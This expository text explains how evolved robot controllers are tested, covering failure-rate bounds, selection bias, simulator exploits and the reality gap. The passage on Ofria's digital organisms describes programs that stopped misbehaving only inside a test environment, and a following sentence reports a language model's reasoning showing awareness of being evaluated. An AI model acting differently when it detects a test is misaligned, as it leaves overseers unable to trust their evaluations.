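Choosing between two controllers is harder when they behave alike but work differently, as C1 and C2 did. If both robots will stay in the arena where they evolved, their scores there are a good basis for the choice, and the internal difference hardly matters. If the robots will be used elsewhere, that difference may determine which of them still works. The buyer could find out by running more trials in the new place, but the old scores are not enough.

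### Trusting a controller in use

Trusting a controller means expecting it to work in future runs. A robot's success in its trials is a reason to expect success in use only if the trials represent the conditions of use. Anyone who argues for judging controllers by their behaviour must therefore also assume that the trials are representative.

Harvey and colleagues were aware of the issue and recommended running the simulated trials in a range of unstructured, changing environments, since a controller evolved to cope with such a range is much more likely to be robust than one evolved in a single, orderly environment. In 1993 Cliff and colleagues added that the range should suit the class of environments in which the robot is meant to work.

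It is hard to decide what the trials have to represent. No trial matches later use in every detail, and most differences are harmless, but the mechanism determines which ones do harm. C1 and C2 evolved in an arena of one fixed size, and Cliff and colleagues point out that both depend on the ratio of the wall height to the floor's diameter, because it affects how bright the centre looks. The trials varied the robot's starting position and heading but not that ratio, so even eight thousand of them would not have shown how the controllers behave when it changes. Taller walls would have made no difference to a robot that had only whiskers and bumpers.

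An experimenter may not need to analyse the network to deal with this. Cliff and colleagues were already working on varying the arena's dimensions from one evaluation to the next, to try to evolve controllers that would work in any circular arena. Tests like that can show whether a robot copes with different walls, but only if someone thinks of varying the walls, and nothing the robots did in the original arena would have suggested doing so.

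## How much does a set of successful trials prove?

An arena robot starts each trial at a new random position and heading, and both its network and its simulated motion are noisy, so the same controller gets different scores in different trials. After only a few trials, it is hard to tell a robot that always succeeds from one that usually does. Evolution makes this harder because selection favours controllers that happened to score well.

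### Average scores and worst scores

An average can hide a serious weakness. A robot that scores 50 in each of four runs has the same average as one that scores 65 three times and 5 once.

In the 1992 comparison by Harvey and colleagues, selecting controllers by their average score raised the average but left the worst runs very poor. Selecting by the worst run brought the average and the worst run much closer together, and the group considered this method far more robust.

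The worst score is a crude measure, though. It tends to fall as the number of trials goes up, since a longer series has more chances to include a bad one. The arena experiment scored each genotype on the worst of eight trials, but a ninth trial would have a one in nine chance of scoring lower than the other eight, because each of the nine is equally likely to be the lowest.

### From a run of successes to a failure rate

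Suppose we set a minimum score and call any trial below it a failure. A controller that fails 5% of its trials passes eight in a row with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. Eight trials would therefore show no failures about two times out of three.

We can also work backwards from a clean record to the failure rates that are compatible with it. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

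p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a controller passes all n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate above which a controller would pass all n less than 5% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a controller failing 5% of trials passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
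| 300 | 1.0% | under 0.001% |

For large n the bound is roughly 3/n, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many trials. One failure in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

The 95% means that someone who uses the method on many controllers will set the bound too low for at most 5% of them. The chance that a particular controller with a clean record has a failure rate below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on how common good controllers were to begin with.

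The tester also has to fix the number of trials in advance. Almost any controller will eventually pass eight trials in a row if the tester keeps going until it does. A controller that fails 40% of its trials takes about 146 trials on average to do so.

### Why the winner's score is too high

These bounds apply to a controller chosen before its trials, but evolutionary selection happens afterwards. Suppose all 60 genotypes in a population fail 40% of their trials. Each has a 1.7% chance of passing eight in a row, so on average one of the 60 will have a perfect record. Selection will favour that one, and anyone who applies the formula to its eight trials will conclude that it fails less than 31% of the time.

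Graded scores have the same problem. If 60 equally good controllers have scores with normally distributed noise, the best score will on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above that controller's true level. Suppose single trials vary with a standard deviation of 10 points and fitness is the average of eight trials. The noise in the fitness then has a standard deviation of 10/√8, or about 3.5 points, so the winner's fitness is on average about 8 points too high.

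Real populations contain better and worse controllers, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If true ability varies as much as the noise does, the winner's score is still about 1.6 standard deviations too high. Equal ability is also plausible, because Harvey's scheme works with a genetically converged population, whose members are all close relatives.

This bias affects the 1992 comparison, because the published graphs show scores from the same runs that evolution used for selection. Choosing the highest worst score favours controllers whose scores happened to fall close together. Suppose 40 equally good controllers each had eight runs with normally distributed noise. The gap between average and worst scores would typically be about 1.4 standard deviations for the controller with the best average, but only about 0.8 for the one with the best worst score. Some of the apparent robustness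 may therefore have been luck, and new runs of the final controllers could have shown how much.

Selection continues after evolution ends, because experimenters choose which controllers to examine and then which experiments to publish. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2009) note in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* that most failed attempts to evolve a working controller have probably gone unpublished.

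Experimenters can correct the winner's inflated score by running the winner again and ignoring the trials that selected it. This takes little time in simulation. The arena experiment ran 48,000 trials in about 24 hours, so 300 fresh ones would have taken about nine minutes. But if the experimenters use the fresh trials to choose between the winners of several populations, they have selected again, and they need another set of trials to score the final choice.

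Nelson (2003), in *Competitive Relative Performance and Fitness Selection for Evolutionary Robotics*, did this kind of retest with robots that played Capture the Flag. During evolution the controllers competed against one another, so a high score could reflect weak opponents. Afterwards, the best controller from each of four populations played 240 games against a hand-written controller in each of three test mazes. The evolved controllers were competitive and could win a modest majority of games in a difficult maze. With 240 games the margin of error is about six percentage points, so winning 55% of them, for example, would still be compatible with an even match.

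### Independent trials in the right conditions

Even fresh trials support the bound only if they are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change another's chance of success. Their conditions must also come from the same range as the conditions of use, in the same proportions. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), the tester draws environments independently from a specified distribution, and the resulting interval is for average performance over that distribution.

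Robot trials are often not independent. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, results may be correlated because trials share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, doesn't reset the scene between jobs, so each job starts from whatever state the last one left. It therefore recommends treating whole runs as the statistical unit or allowing for the dependence between jobs. Suppose a robot completes 300 jobs without failure, in ten runs of 30. If the jobs in a run always succeed or fail together, the tester has only ten independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 1%.

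The right unit to count also depends on the claim. Three hundred trials of one arena controller are evidence about that controller, but evidence about the method has to come from separate populations. The Sussex group typically evolved eight at a time. If four of the eight do well, the 95% interval for the method's success rate runs from about 22% to 78%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language models to set up robot training, likewise counts independent training runs. Its ten successes in ten runs give an interval from 72% to 100%.

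Extra trials reduce sampling error, but they can't make up for conditions the trials leave out. In the first 1992 experiment, the office-wandering robots always started from the same position and heading, and only noise made one run differ from the next. Thousands of these runs would measure the failure rate from that starting point very precisely, but not the failure rate from the other end of the office.

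A little algebra makes the limit clear. Let q be the share of real use that takes place under conditions missing from the trials. Let p be the failure rate under the tested conditions and f the rate under the missing ones. The failure rate in use is then

(1 − q)p + qf

More trials narrow the estimate of p but leave f unknown. If q is 10%, a controller that has passed a million trials could still fail in up to 10% of its use. More trials do help if the missing condition is merely uncommon and the tester samples at random from the real mixture of conditions. If a condition makes up 10% of use, eight random trials have a 43% chance of missing it, while 300 would almost certainly include it. But the tester can only do this with access to the real mixture.

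Simulated trials raise the same difficulty, since they are all samples from the simulator. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, cites a controller that succeeded at the same task in 6 of 50 trials in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm. Sampling error can't plausibly explain such a gap. In this case the simulation was too pessimistic, and running ten times as many simulated trials would have narrowed the uncertainty around its success rate without correcting the error.

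### How many trials roboticists run now

Many roboticists now train controllers, which they call policies, from human demonstrations or by reinforcement learning. The same arithmetic applies to these policies, and much of the published evidence is thin. Abuelsamen surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of the 89 that reported experiments on a real robot, 19 did not give the number of trials. Among papers that gave a number for each task or condition, the most common number was ten trials.

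*RoboLab* (2026) reports that when the success rate is near 50%, ten trials leave a margin of about 30 percentage points either way, and it recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task. Abuelsamen calculates that 20 trials each are too few to distinguish two controllers whose success rates differ by 20 points. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, with a target of 30 trials for each of seven controllers on each of 12 tasks and a total of 3,118 trials run. Yet even 30 trials without a failure would leave an upper bound of almost 10% on the failure rate.

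In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute tested whether a two-armed robot does better if its controller first trains on many tasks and then specialises in one, compared with training on that task alone. For each controller, task and set of conditions, they ran 50 trials on real robots and generally 200 in simulation. The results are based on 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

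The team put much of its effort into making the trials comparable. For each starting state, the operator arranged the objects to match a reference image, then ran every controller from that state in random order without knowing which one was running. In simulation, the team drew new starting states instead of reusing those from training. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of cases.

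Even so, many comparisons remained undecided. On 16 simulated tasks that had been part of the broad training, the specialised controller was statistically better than the single-task one on only three under normal conditions, and on ten when the team changed conditions such as lighting, textures and camera positions. On a real breakfast-table task, the single-task controller never succeeded in 50 trials. The formula for failures also works for successes, so the upper bound on its success rate was 5.8%. The team also point out that their intervals apply to the particular controllers they trained and don't include the variation from retraining.

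Testers can save trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, if they use a test that allows for this. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one that works like a series of bets. The evidence that a new controller beats an old one starts at X = 1. After each pair of trials, the tester multiplies it as follows:

Xₙ₊₁ = [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)] Xₙ

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old controllers' scores, and ξ is the size of the bet, which the tester sets before seeing the result. All three are between 0 and 1. If the new controller is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check X after every pair and stop when it reaches 20, with no more than a 5% risk of a false positive. With ξ fixed at 0.5, X would reach 20 after eight pairs in a row in which the new controller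 succeeded and the old one failed.

Snyder and colleagues applied several such tests to the Toyota data. On five real-robot tasks with a budget of 500 trials, the most efficient test for plain success or failure needed 376. It reached a decision on two tasks and used the full budget on the other three. All of these tests still require independent trials.

### What one number leaves out

Nelson and colleagues thought it difficult or impossible to tell a well-trained network from a poorly trained one "by any means other than direct testing". If they are right, any judgement of a network depends heavily on what the tests record. Their survey sorts fitness functions by how much the designer must already know about the solution, and separates terms that measure how a robot acts from terms that measure what it achieves.

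Floreano and Mondada's fitness function for a Khepera robot in a looping maze measures only how the robot acts. At each moment the robot earns

f = mean(v_l, v_r) × (1 − √|v_l − v_r|) × (1 − s)

where v_l and v_r are the speeds of the left and right wheels and s is the strongest reading from the robot's obstacle sensors. The three factors reward speed, driving straight and keeping clear of walls. With all values scaled from 0 to 1, a robot that drives straight at full speed with a sensor reading of 0.5 earns 0.5. So does one that drives straight at half speed with nothing nearby. A user who worried about collisions would care which it was, but the score is the same.

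Adding up scores over time hides the order of events as well. If we ignore the small rewards for approaching the centre of the arena, a robot that arrives at timestep 40 and stays until the end scores 60. A robot that arrives at timestep 20, stays for 60 timesteps and then leaves also scores 60, though only the first robot has done the task.

Scores that measure only achievement have different weaknesses. Macinnes and Di Paolo evolved the bodies and controllers of small modular robots and scored them on distance travelled. They let each robot settle before measuring, because otherwise it could have scored by falling over. In another experiment in the survey, a winged robot earned fitness for height. Its score rose as it learned to generate lift, but it never generated enough to get off the ground.

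A success rate alone leaves out even more. As Snyder and colleagues point out, a robot that completes 90% of a task every time and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero. In the Toyota team's simulations, a specialised controller succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 attempts to turn a cup upside down. In 89 of the 133 failures, the robot never left its starting pose. Knowing about that specific fault is probably more useful than knowing the percentage. In a different task, turning a mug the right way up, success was lower in simulation than on the real robot. When the team cut the real trials off at the simulator's time limit, the real success rate fell to a similarly low level, so the simulator's shorter limit may explain much of the difference.

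Partial credit recovers some of this information and can reduce the number of trials needed. The Toyota team divided each of their longer tasks into milestones, such as grasping the apple, and recorded the share the robot completed. When Snyder and colleagues reanalysed the five real-robot tasks using these scores, their test needed 286 trials instead of 376. On an apple-slicing task, 29 trials per controller were enough to tell the controllers apart using partial credit, while 50 had not been enough using success rates.

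The two analyses measure different things, however. A controller can reach more milestones on average and still finish the task less often, for example if it reliably gets through the early steps but fails at the last one, so someone who needs sliced apples should still count completed tasks.

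## How do controllers that pass their tests fail elsewhere?

An evolved controller can rely on features of its trials that nobody meant to matter, such as the time of day or an arithmetic error in the simulator. If one of these features changes, the controller may fail, even if it has passed many trials. The Sussex group found this out with their gantry robot, which was built from a camera and a mirror.

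### Reflected light and daylight

The gantry robot is a cylinder 15 centimetres across that moves around an enclosure with mostly dark walls. Its controller receives only three brightness values from the camera, each averaged over a circular patch of the image. The size and position of the patches evolve along with the network. Harvey and colleagues gave each of the 30 controllers in a generation four trials of about 25 seconds. All four started in the same corner, with the robot facing a different way each time, and only the worst score counted.

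The first target was a strip of white paper 150 centimetres long on one wall. The score was

E₁ = Σᵢ Yᵢ

where Yᵢ is the robot's distance from the opposite wall at the i-th of 20 moments during the trial. A robot earned the most by reaching the white wall early and staying there. For the second task, the group replaced the strip with one only 22 centimetres wide, and scored robots on how close they stayed to its centre. The best controller for the wide target did very poorly on the narrow one, and a different member of the same population did best.

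After more evolution, the group tested several of the narrow-target controllers from new starting positions and with a moving target. Some tended to chase spots of light reflected on the walls. In the earlier trials, the paper target had stayed in one place and the robot had always started from the same corner, so a controller could steer partly by other bright features and still score well.

Daylight caused a similar problem. Controllers that worked well in the daytime did not work well at night under artificial light alone, and vice versa. Scoring one controller took only about three minutes, so no controller had to work in both kinds of light, and selection could favour one that worked in the afternoon but would be useless after dark. The group then shielded the gantry from most of the daylight, which kept the conditions steadier but did not make the controllers more tolerant of changes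 in light.

Harvey and colleagues noticed another possible cue in the robot itself. Two thin vertical bolts held its lower part in place and appeared as dark bars in the image whenever the mirror faced them. A controller could in principle have used the bars as a crude compass, which would have worked in every trial on this robot but not on one without the bolts.

A controller can even pass its tests by responding to an incidental cue instead of doing the task. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected 32 accounts of unexpected results from researchers who evolve programs and robots in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). They selected these from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such results can occur but not how often.

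In one experiment, simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters changed which objects were which every generation, so that evolution could not build the answers into the network. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what the agent sensed. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so an agent could be right every time by doing the opposite of whatever had just earned a reward. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

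### Following a target that had never moved

Other gantry controllers worked in conditions far beyond those of their trials. The best of the narrow-target controllers had been scored only on a stationary target, but it could also follow a moving one, a white cylinder that the researchers pushed around the enclosure. It reached the paper target from widely varying starting positions, with the target in different places, and when the target was smaller or a different shape.

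Harvey and colleagues analysed the network to find out why. The network used only two of its three patches. When both were dark, the robot turned on the spot. When patch 1 was bright, the robot drove straight ahead, regardless of patch 2. When patch 1 was dark and patch 2 was fairly bright, it drove in a curve.

A robot with this controller turns until white paper appears in patch 1, then drives towards it. This also works for a moving target, because the robot starts turning again whenever the target leaves patch 1. The curve made the tracking surprisingly smooth, presumably because a target that left patch 1 was often still partly in patch 2, so the robot could change direction without stopping to spin.

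The fitness function would give this controller the same score as one that relied on reflections, provided both reached the paper equally well in the trials. A training score can therefore understate or overstate how well a controller generalises.

A comparison run started from the same random network but used only the narrow target, without the wide one first. High-scoring controllers appeared after 15 generations, but they did much worse than the best controller from the first run when the group varied the task. With so few runs, we can't tell whether starting with the wide target explains the difference.

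Even the successful controller depended on a software error, which had switched off the robot's touch sensors and turned one of the touch inputs into a source of random values between 0 and 0.25. The evolved network used this noise in the feedback loops that made the robot turn. Fixing the error might therefore have disrupted the controller, even though it had coped with every change the group made to the target.

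### Approaching a triangle without recognising triangles

For a third task, the group put two pieces of white paper on the same wall. One was a rectangle 21 centimetres wide and 29.5 centimetres high, and the other was a triangle of the same width and height. The robot gained points for getting closer to the triangle, at triple the rate once it was near, and lost points for going near the rectangle. The group started it from four positions near the opposite wall, chosen so as not to favour either shape. The fittest controller approached the triangle from all four, and behaved similarly from many other positions near that wall.

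One might conclude that this robot can recognise triangles. Its network, however, responds only to the brightness of two patches in the image.

| Patch 1 | Patch 2 | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | Dark | Turns |
| Bright | Dark | Turns |
| Bright | Bright | Turns |
| Dark | Bright | Drives straight ahead |

Suppose the robot turns until patch 2 falls on the white paper rectangle and patch 1 on the dark wall. It then drives forward, and the rectangle looks larger as the robot gets closer. Once the rectangle fills both patches, the robot turns away.

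If the robot approaches the triangle instead, patch 1 also becomes bright, and the robot begins to turn. But because of where the patches lie relative to the triangle's outline, a slight turn makes patch 1 dark again while patch 2 stays on the paper. The robot then continues towards the triangle, only slightly off its original path.

This procedure depends on how the edges of these particular pieces of paper appear in two particular patches, and does not count corners or compare outlines. The robot might well ignore an upside-down triangle or approach a tilted rectangle. Trials with only the original two shapes cannot distinguish this mechanism from a general ability to recognise triangles. The arena controller C1 similarly relied on its surroundings, and failed when the walls were low.

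### Errors in the simulator

A simulator introduces features of its own, because its physics is only approximately right. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, and at first calculated their movements with Euler's method. This method advances time in short steps and ignores changes in speed and force within each step. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, the approximation adds energy. If each step lasts h and the part's angular frequency is ω, which is 2π times the number of swings per second, then

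Eₙ₊₁ = (1 + ω²h²) Eₙ

where Eₙ is the energy after n steps. When ωh is 0.01, a hundred steps add about 1% to the energy. When ωh is 0.1, they multiply it by 2.7. The error is therefore negligible for slow movements and large for fast ones. According to Lehman and colleagues, some of Sims's swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

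Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing them back up, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor.

Someone watching these creatures would probably notice that something was wrong, but the scores alone would not reveal it. In a 1997 experiment by Robert Feldt, the scores were badly misleading. Feldt was evolving software to slow down aircraft landing on a carrier by controlling the pressure on two drums attached to a cable. A solution scored well if it put little stress on the aircraft and pilot. Some solutions produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero.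 The simulator then recorded no stress and gave a perfect score.

On a real aircraft carrier, the same software would have applied an enormous force to the plane, so it was a terrible solution despite its top score. Feldt became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, when the problem should have taken many generations.

Some strange solutions do not depend on errors in the simulated physics. Sims's first attempts to evolve walking produced tall, rigid creatures that scored by falling over, a solution that Macinnes and Di Paolo guarded against. A more accurate simulator would not have prevented this, because a tall, rigid body would fall over in reality too.

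### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. To study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, Ofria tried to stop their copying rate from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

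The copying rates stayed level at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment, unlike the main one, always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the system let them back into the population, where they copied themselves quickly.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment. This helped, but the rates continued to rise. Some organisms now performed the useful tasks at random. One that performed them half of the time had a 50% chance of seeming slow in its test, without needing to recognise the test, and could still speed up afterwards.

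Testing each mutant more than once would have caught most of these organisms, since one that performs a task half the time has less than a one in a thousand chance of seeming slow in every one of ten independent tests. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

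This required only that the test inputs differed from the usual ones and that behaviour which led to deletion in the test was an advantage everywhere else. The organisms did not need to intend anything. In contrast, selection of the arena robots depended only on their trials, so a controller gained nothing by behaving differently outside them.

The risk arises when experimenters use a test to remove behaviour that another part of the selection process rewards. Current language models also show signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

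### The reality gap and its sources

A controller can lose performance outside the simulator even if it doesn't exploit a glaring error, because ordinary inaccuracies may be enough. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the inaccuracies from the loss. They reserve "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and call the resulting change in performance the "performance gap":

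G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where π is the controller and J is its expected total reward in each environment.

A large difference between the environments does not always produce a large performance gap. For example, a robot that steers by touch performs just as well if the simulator gets the colours wrong. A small performance gap does not prove success either, since a robot that scores zero in both environments has no gap.

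Aljalbout and colleagues trace the differences between simulation and reality to four sources.

| Source | What a simulator may leave out | Possible effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Bending parts, complex friction, falling battery voltage | It loses its grip on an object or moves with too little force |
| Perception | Lens distortion, noise that varies with distance and lighting | It fails to recognise objects or gets lost |
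| Actuation | Delays and dead zones in motors, hidden filters in their control software | It moves jerkily or late |
| System design | Lost messages, safety stops, different control frequencies | It freezes or becomes unstable |

They define the dynamics part of the gap as

G_dyn = E[D(T_sim(s, a), T_real(s, a))]

Here s is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and a is the robot's action. T_sim and T_real describe what happens next in simulation and in reality, and D measures how much they differ. E is the average over states and actions that occur in the real world.

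That average can be small even when the simulator is seriously wrong in states that nobody thought to check, and an evolved controller can take the simulated robot into those states. Feldt's simulator may have been accurate for every ordinary landing, since its error appeared only at enormous forces. A comparison with ordinary landings would have missed the error, but evolution produced controllers that exploited it almost at once.

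Working with physical equipment reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. The gantry robot had no wheels, so software converted the network's wheel commands into movements of the overhead frame. The software gave the robot momentum when it travelled but not when it turned, which made many early, random controllers turn jerkily on the spot. Evolving on real hardware can also tie a controller to that hardware. Thompson's circuit, for example, depended on the temperature of the laboratory and the quirks of one chip.

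But a strange mechanism can also be robust. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small physical robots that drove towards a light. The standard hand-designed controller, from Braitenberg's *Vehicles*, makes slight corrections to the left and right. Many of the evolved robots instead spun towards the light in loops. Lehman and colleagues report that spinning was less affected than the standard design by differences between individual robots, was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner, and still worked at high motor speeds, when the standard design could not adjust quickly enough.

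### Moving evolved signals to a new simulator

When robots evolve together, each one's behaviour becomes part of the other's training conditions. In *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) tested what happens to a pair of such controllers when the physics changes. The controllers had evolved in a two-dimensional simulator, and Montes-Gonzalez moved them, without further evolution, to a three-dimensional one with friction, inertia and realistic collisions.

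The two simulated robots, A and B, had to find food among obstacles in an arena 1.5 metres square, and could send each other a signal. Montes-Gonzalez first had to adjust the software that converted the networks' outputs into movement. A turn command had made the robots rotate on the spot in two dimensions, but an early three-dimensional version also drove them forwards, so they slid along walls instead of turning away.

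A robot reached the food if it came within 8 centimetres of it. In 30 runs with different starting positions, A did this once and B never did, but A generally came much closer. Each run was also given a closeness score, e^(−d/c), where d is the robot's shortest distance from the food in metres and c is 1 for A and 1.25 for B. A's average score of 0.82 corresponds to about 20 centimetres, and B's average of 0.58 to about 67 centimetres. In seven of its failed runs, A missed the threshold by less than a centimetre.

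Montes-Gonzalez suspected that B was receiving enough information but could not navigate well enough to use it. A follow-up test repeated the same 30 runs, except that when a robot received a signal while still far from the food, its network also received the direction of the sender. B got closer to the food in seven runs but still never reached it, which fits the explanation.

However, the change overwrote the network's existing input for the direction of the food. B gained one useful piece of information and lost another, so the result is weak evidence of what extra information alone would have done. There is also no success rate for the same two controllers in their original simulator, so the size of the loss is unknown.

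Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation*, tested controllers that had evolved for another 150 generations in three dimensions. In tests of up to 25 simulated seconds, A reached the food 49.8% of the time and B 71.2%, whereas robots in the two-dimensional simulator succeeded almost every time.

When Montes-Gonzalez cut the time limit to 8.3 seconds, the same controllers succeeded only 15.7% and 21.0% of the time. At their top speed of 15 centimetres per second, the robots could travel only 1.25 metres in that time, so even a competent robot would often have failed to arrive.

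Switching the signal off had no clear effect on success, with A at 49.0% and B at 73.4%, but the signal seemed to matter when a robot was stuck. In the 25-second tests, stuck robots got free at 12.2% of the decision points where they heard a signal and at 1.5% of those where they didn't. Montes-Gonzalez found a stronger version of the same pattern in two dimensions and concluded that the signal mainly helped stuck robots in both simulators.

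This conclusion is less secure than it appears. The significance test treated the 2,054 decision points with a signal as independent, but they came from only 150 runs. Robots also signalled only after reaching the food, so stuck robots that heard a signal may have been in easier arenas to begin with. Comparing success with the signal on and off avoids that problem, and it showed no benefit. An association between hearing a signal and getting free clearly persisted after the move, but it may or may not have been useful.

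Montes-Gonzalez also suggests that B's bias towards right turns, which was harmless in two dimensions, led to long one-way turns and more stalling in three. B may have failed some runs because of this, but it was still more successful than A, so the bias can't explain why A did worse.

A third experiment may explain why the signal mattered so little. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) evolved pairs of robots directly in a three-dimensional simulator and rewarded them only for time spent on the food. When the robots had a compass that pointed to the food, they stopped using the signal. That result comes from a single run, but the robots in both transfer experiments also had an input for the food's direction, so they may have had little to learn from each other.

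Three runs without the compass, in an arena one metre square, produced similar scores in different ways. In one run, the robots evolved a signal linked to the food. In another, they signalled constantly, and in the third they did not use the signal. When Montes-Gonzalez tested these controllers in larger arenas, the one with the food-linked signal held up best.

A likely reason is that robots come across the food by chance less often in the larger arena, so a partner's signal that it has found food becomes more valuable. The food was a circle with a radius of 10 centimetres, which covers about 3% of an arena one metre square but only 1.4% of one 1.5 metres square. Each strategy had only one run, so some of the difference may be luck, but the scores in the small arena did not indicate which pair would do best in the larger one.

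## How can tests be designed to predict performance in new conditions?

Montes-Gonzalez tested each pair of robots in a larger arena to find out which pair coped best. This method works when the experimenter knows what might change. It is harder to prepare for differences that nobody can list in full, such as all the ways a simulator departs from the real world.

Jakobi (1997) argued in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that a simulator can be wrong about nearly everything, as long as controllers can't gain by relying on its errors. Nobody needs to list the errors if that condition is met.

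### Making a simulator unreliable on purpose

The designer first picks the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task requires, such as how the wheels respond to the motors and how a sensor responds to a wall. Jakobi calls these the base set, and the simulator models them roughly. The rest of the simulator corresponds to nothing in the real world and is included only because the program can't run without it.

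The designer then makes both of them vary from one trial to the next. The filler varies so much that a controller relying on it will fail some of its trials and lose fitness. The base set varies only a little, by roughly as much as the designer thinks the model could be wrong. A controller will work on the real robot if it meets two conditions:

- It relies only on the base set.
- It tolerates the errors in the simulator's model of the base set.

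A robot counts as working if it does its task reliably, even if it doesn't move exactly as it did in simulation. A controller that meets the two conditions will work almost by definition, so the open question is whether random variation forces controllers to meet them.

Conditions have to vary between trials, because a controller can rely on noise that is equally strong in every trial. The touch-only arena robot, for example, needed noise to start moving. In earlier Sussex experiments, controllers evolved in a simulator with too much noise came to depend on it and failed badly on the real robot.

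### A maze, a triangle and eight legs

Jakobi first tried the method on a memory task for the Khepera robot. The robot drives down a corridor, passes a lamp on one side, and then has to turn towards that side at a T-junction.

The simulator modelled a T-maze as two separate straight corridors, with no junction. Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimetres, so in most of a T-maze they give the same readings as in a straight corridor, which is easy to model. The program moved the robot down the first corridor, then turned it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second, facing the wall. This left a wall right behind the robot, where a real maze has the opening it came through. Because a real maze has no wall there, the simulator made the sensors facing it return high values in some trials and low or random values in others. It also varied the corridors' width, from 13 to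 23 centimetres, and the responses of the wheels and sensors.

The simulator was about 300 lines of code. A thousand generations ran in about four hours, and would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot. Jakobi ran a typical evolved controller on a real Khepera 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 centimetres wide, and it took the correct turn every time. If we treat the trials as independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 4.9%. The narrowest corridor was narrower than any in the simulator, so the controller also succeeded at a width outside its training conditions.

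The gantry robot was a harder test. According to Jakobi, the controllers that Harvey and colleagues had evolved to approach a triangle were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting. When the laboratory hung lamps that flashed at different rates above the arena, the controllers failed completely.

Under the flashing lamps, a pixel showing black wall could have any brightness from 0 to 13, while one showing a white shape was almost always at 14 or 15. The base set included those two ranges and the robot's movement, but the exact values within the ranges were arbitrary. If the simulator had always returned 7 for black wall, controllers could have come to depend on that value. The values therefore flickered over time in some trials, changed as the robot turned in others, and stayed fixed in others. The simulator also shifted the corners of the shapes by up to 5 centimetres and tilted the view,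 because the real mirror was slightly warped.

With the lamps flashing, the resulting controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials. One of the five failures happened while Jakobi was polishing the robot's rails and blocking the light. Three others came from the same starting position, with the triangle on the left. The robot failed 3 of its 25 trials from that setup, or 12%, compared with 2.5% overall. In all three, it missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time, so a longer limit would probably have helped.

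This is much better than 80%, but the simulator may not be the only reason. The type of network Harvey and colleagues had used never evolved into a reliable controller in the new simulator, so Jakobi switched to another type and evolved it for nearly 6,000 generations. The failed attempts also show a drawback of the method, since evolution produces no reliable controller if the conditions vary too much.

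The third robot had eight legs, each with one motor for swinging it and another for lifting it. Simulating 16 motors is difficult, because legs can collide, drag or push against each other. Jakobi, in *Running Across the Reality Gap*, avoided the problem by modelling only what happens when the robot walks well. Each side of the robot moves at a speed of

v = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is how far leg i pushes the body forwards, and wᵢ runs from 0 for a fully raised leg to 1 for a fully lowered one. Suppose two legs on one side are mostly lowered, with a weight of 0.8, and push the body forwards by 0.1 each. The other two swing the opposite way with a weight of 0.2. The side moves by 2 × 0.08 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.12.

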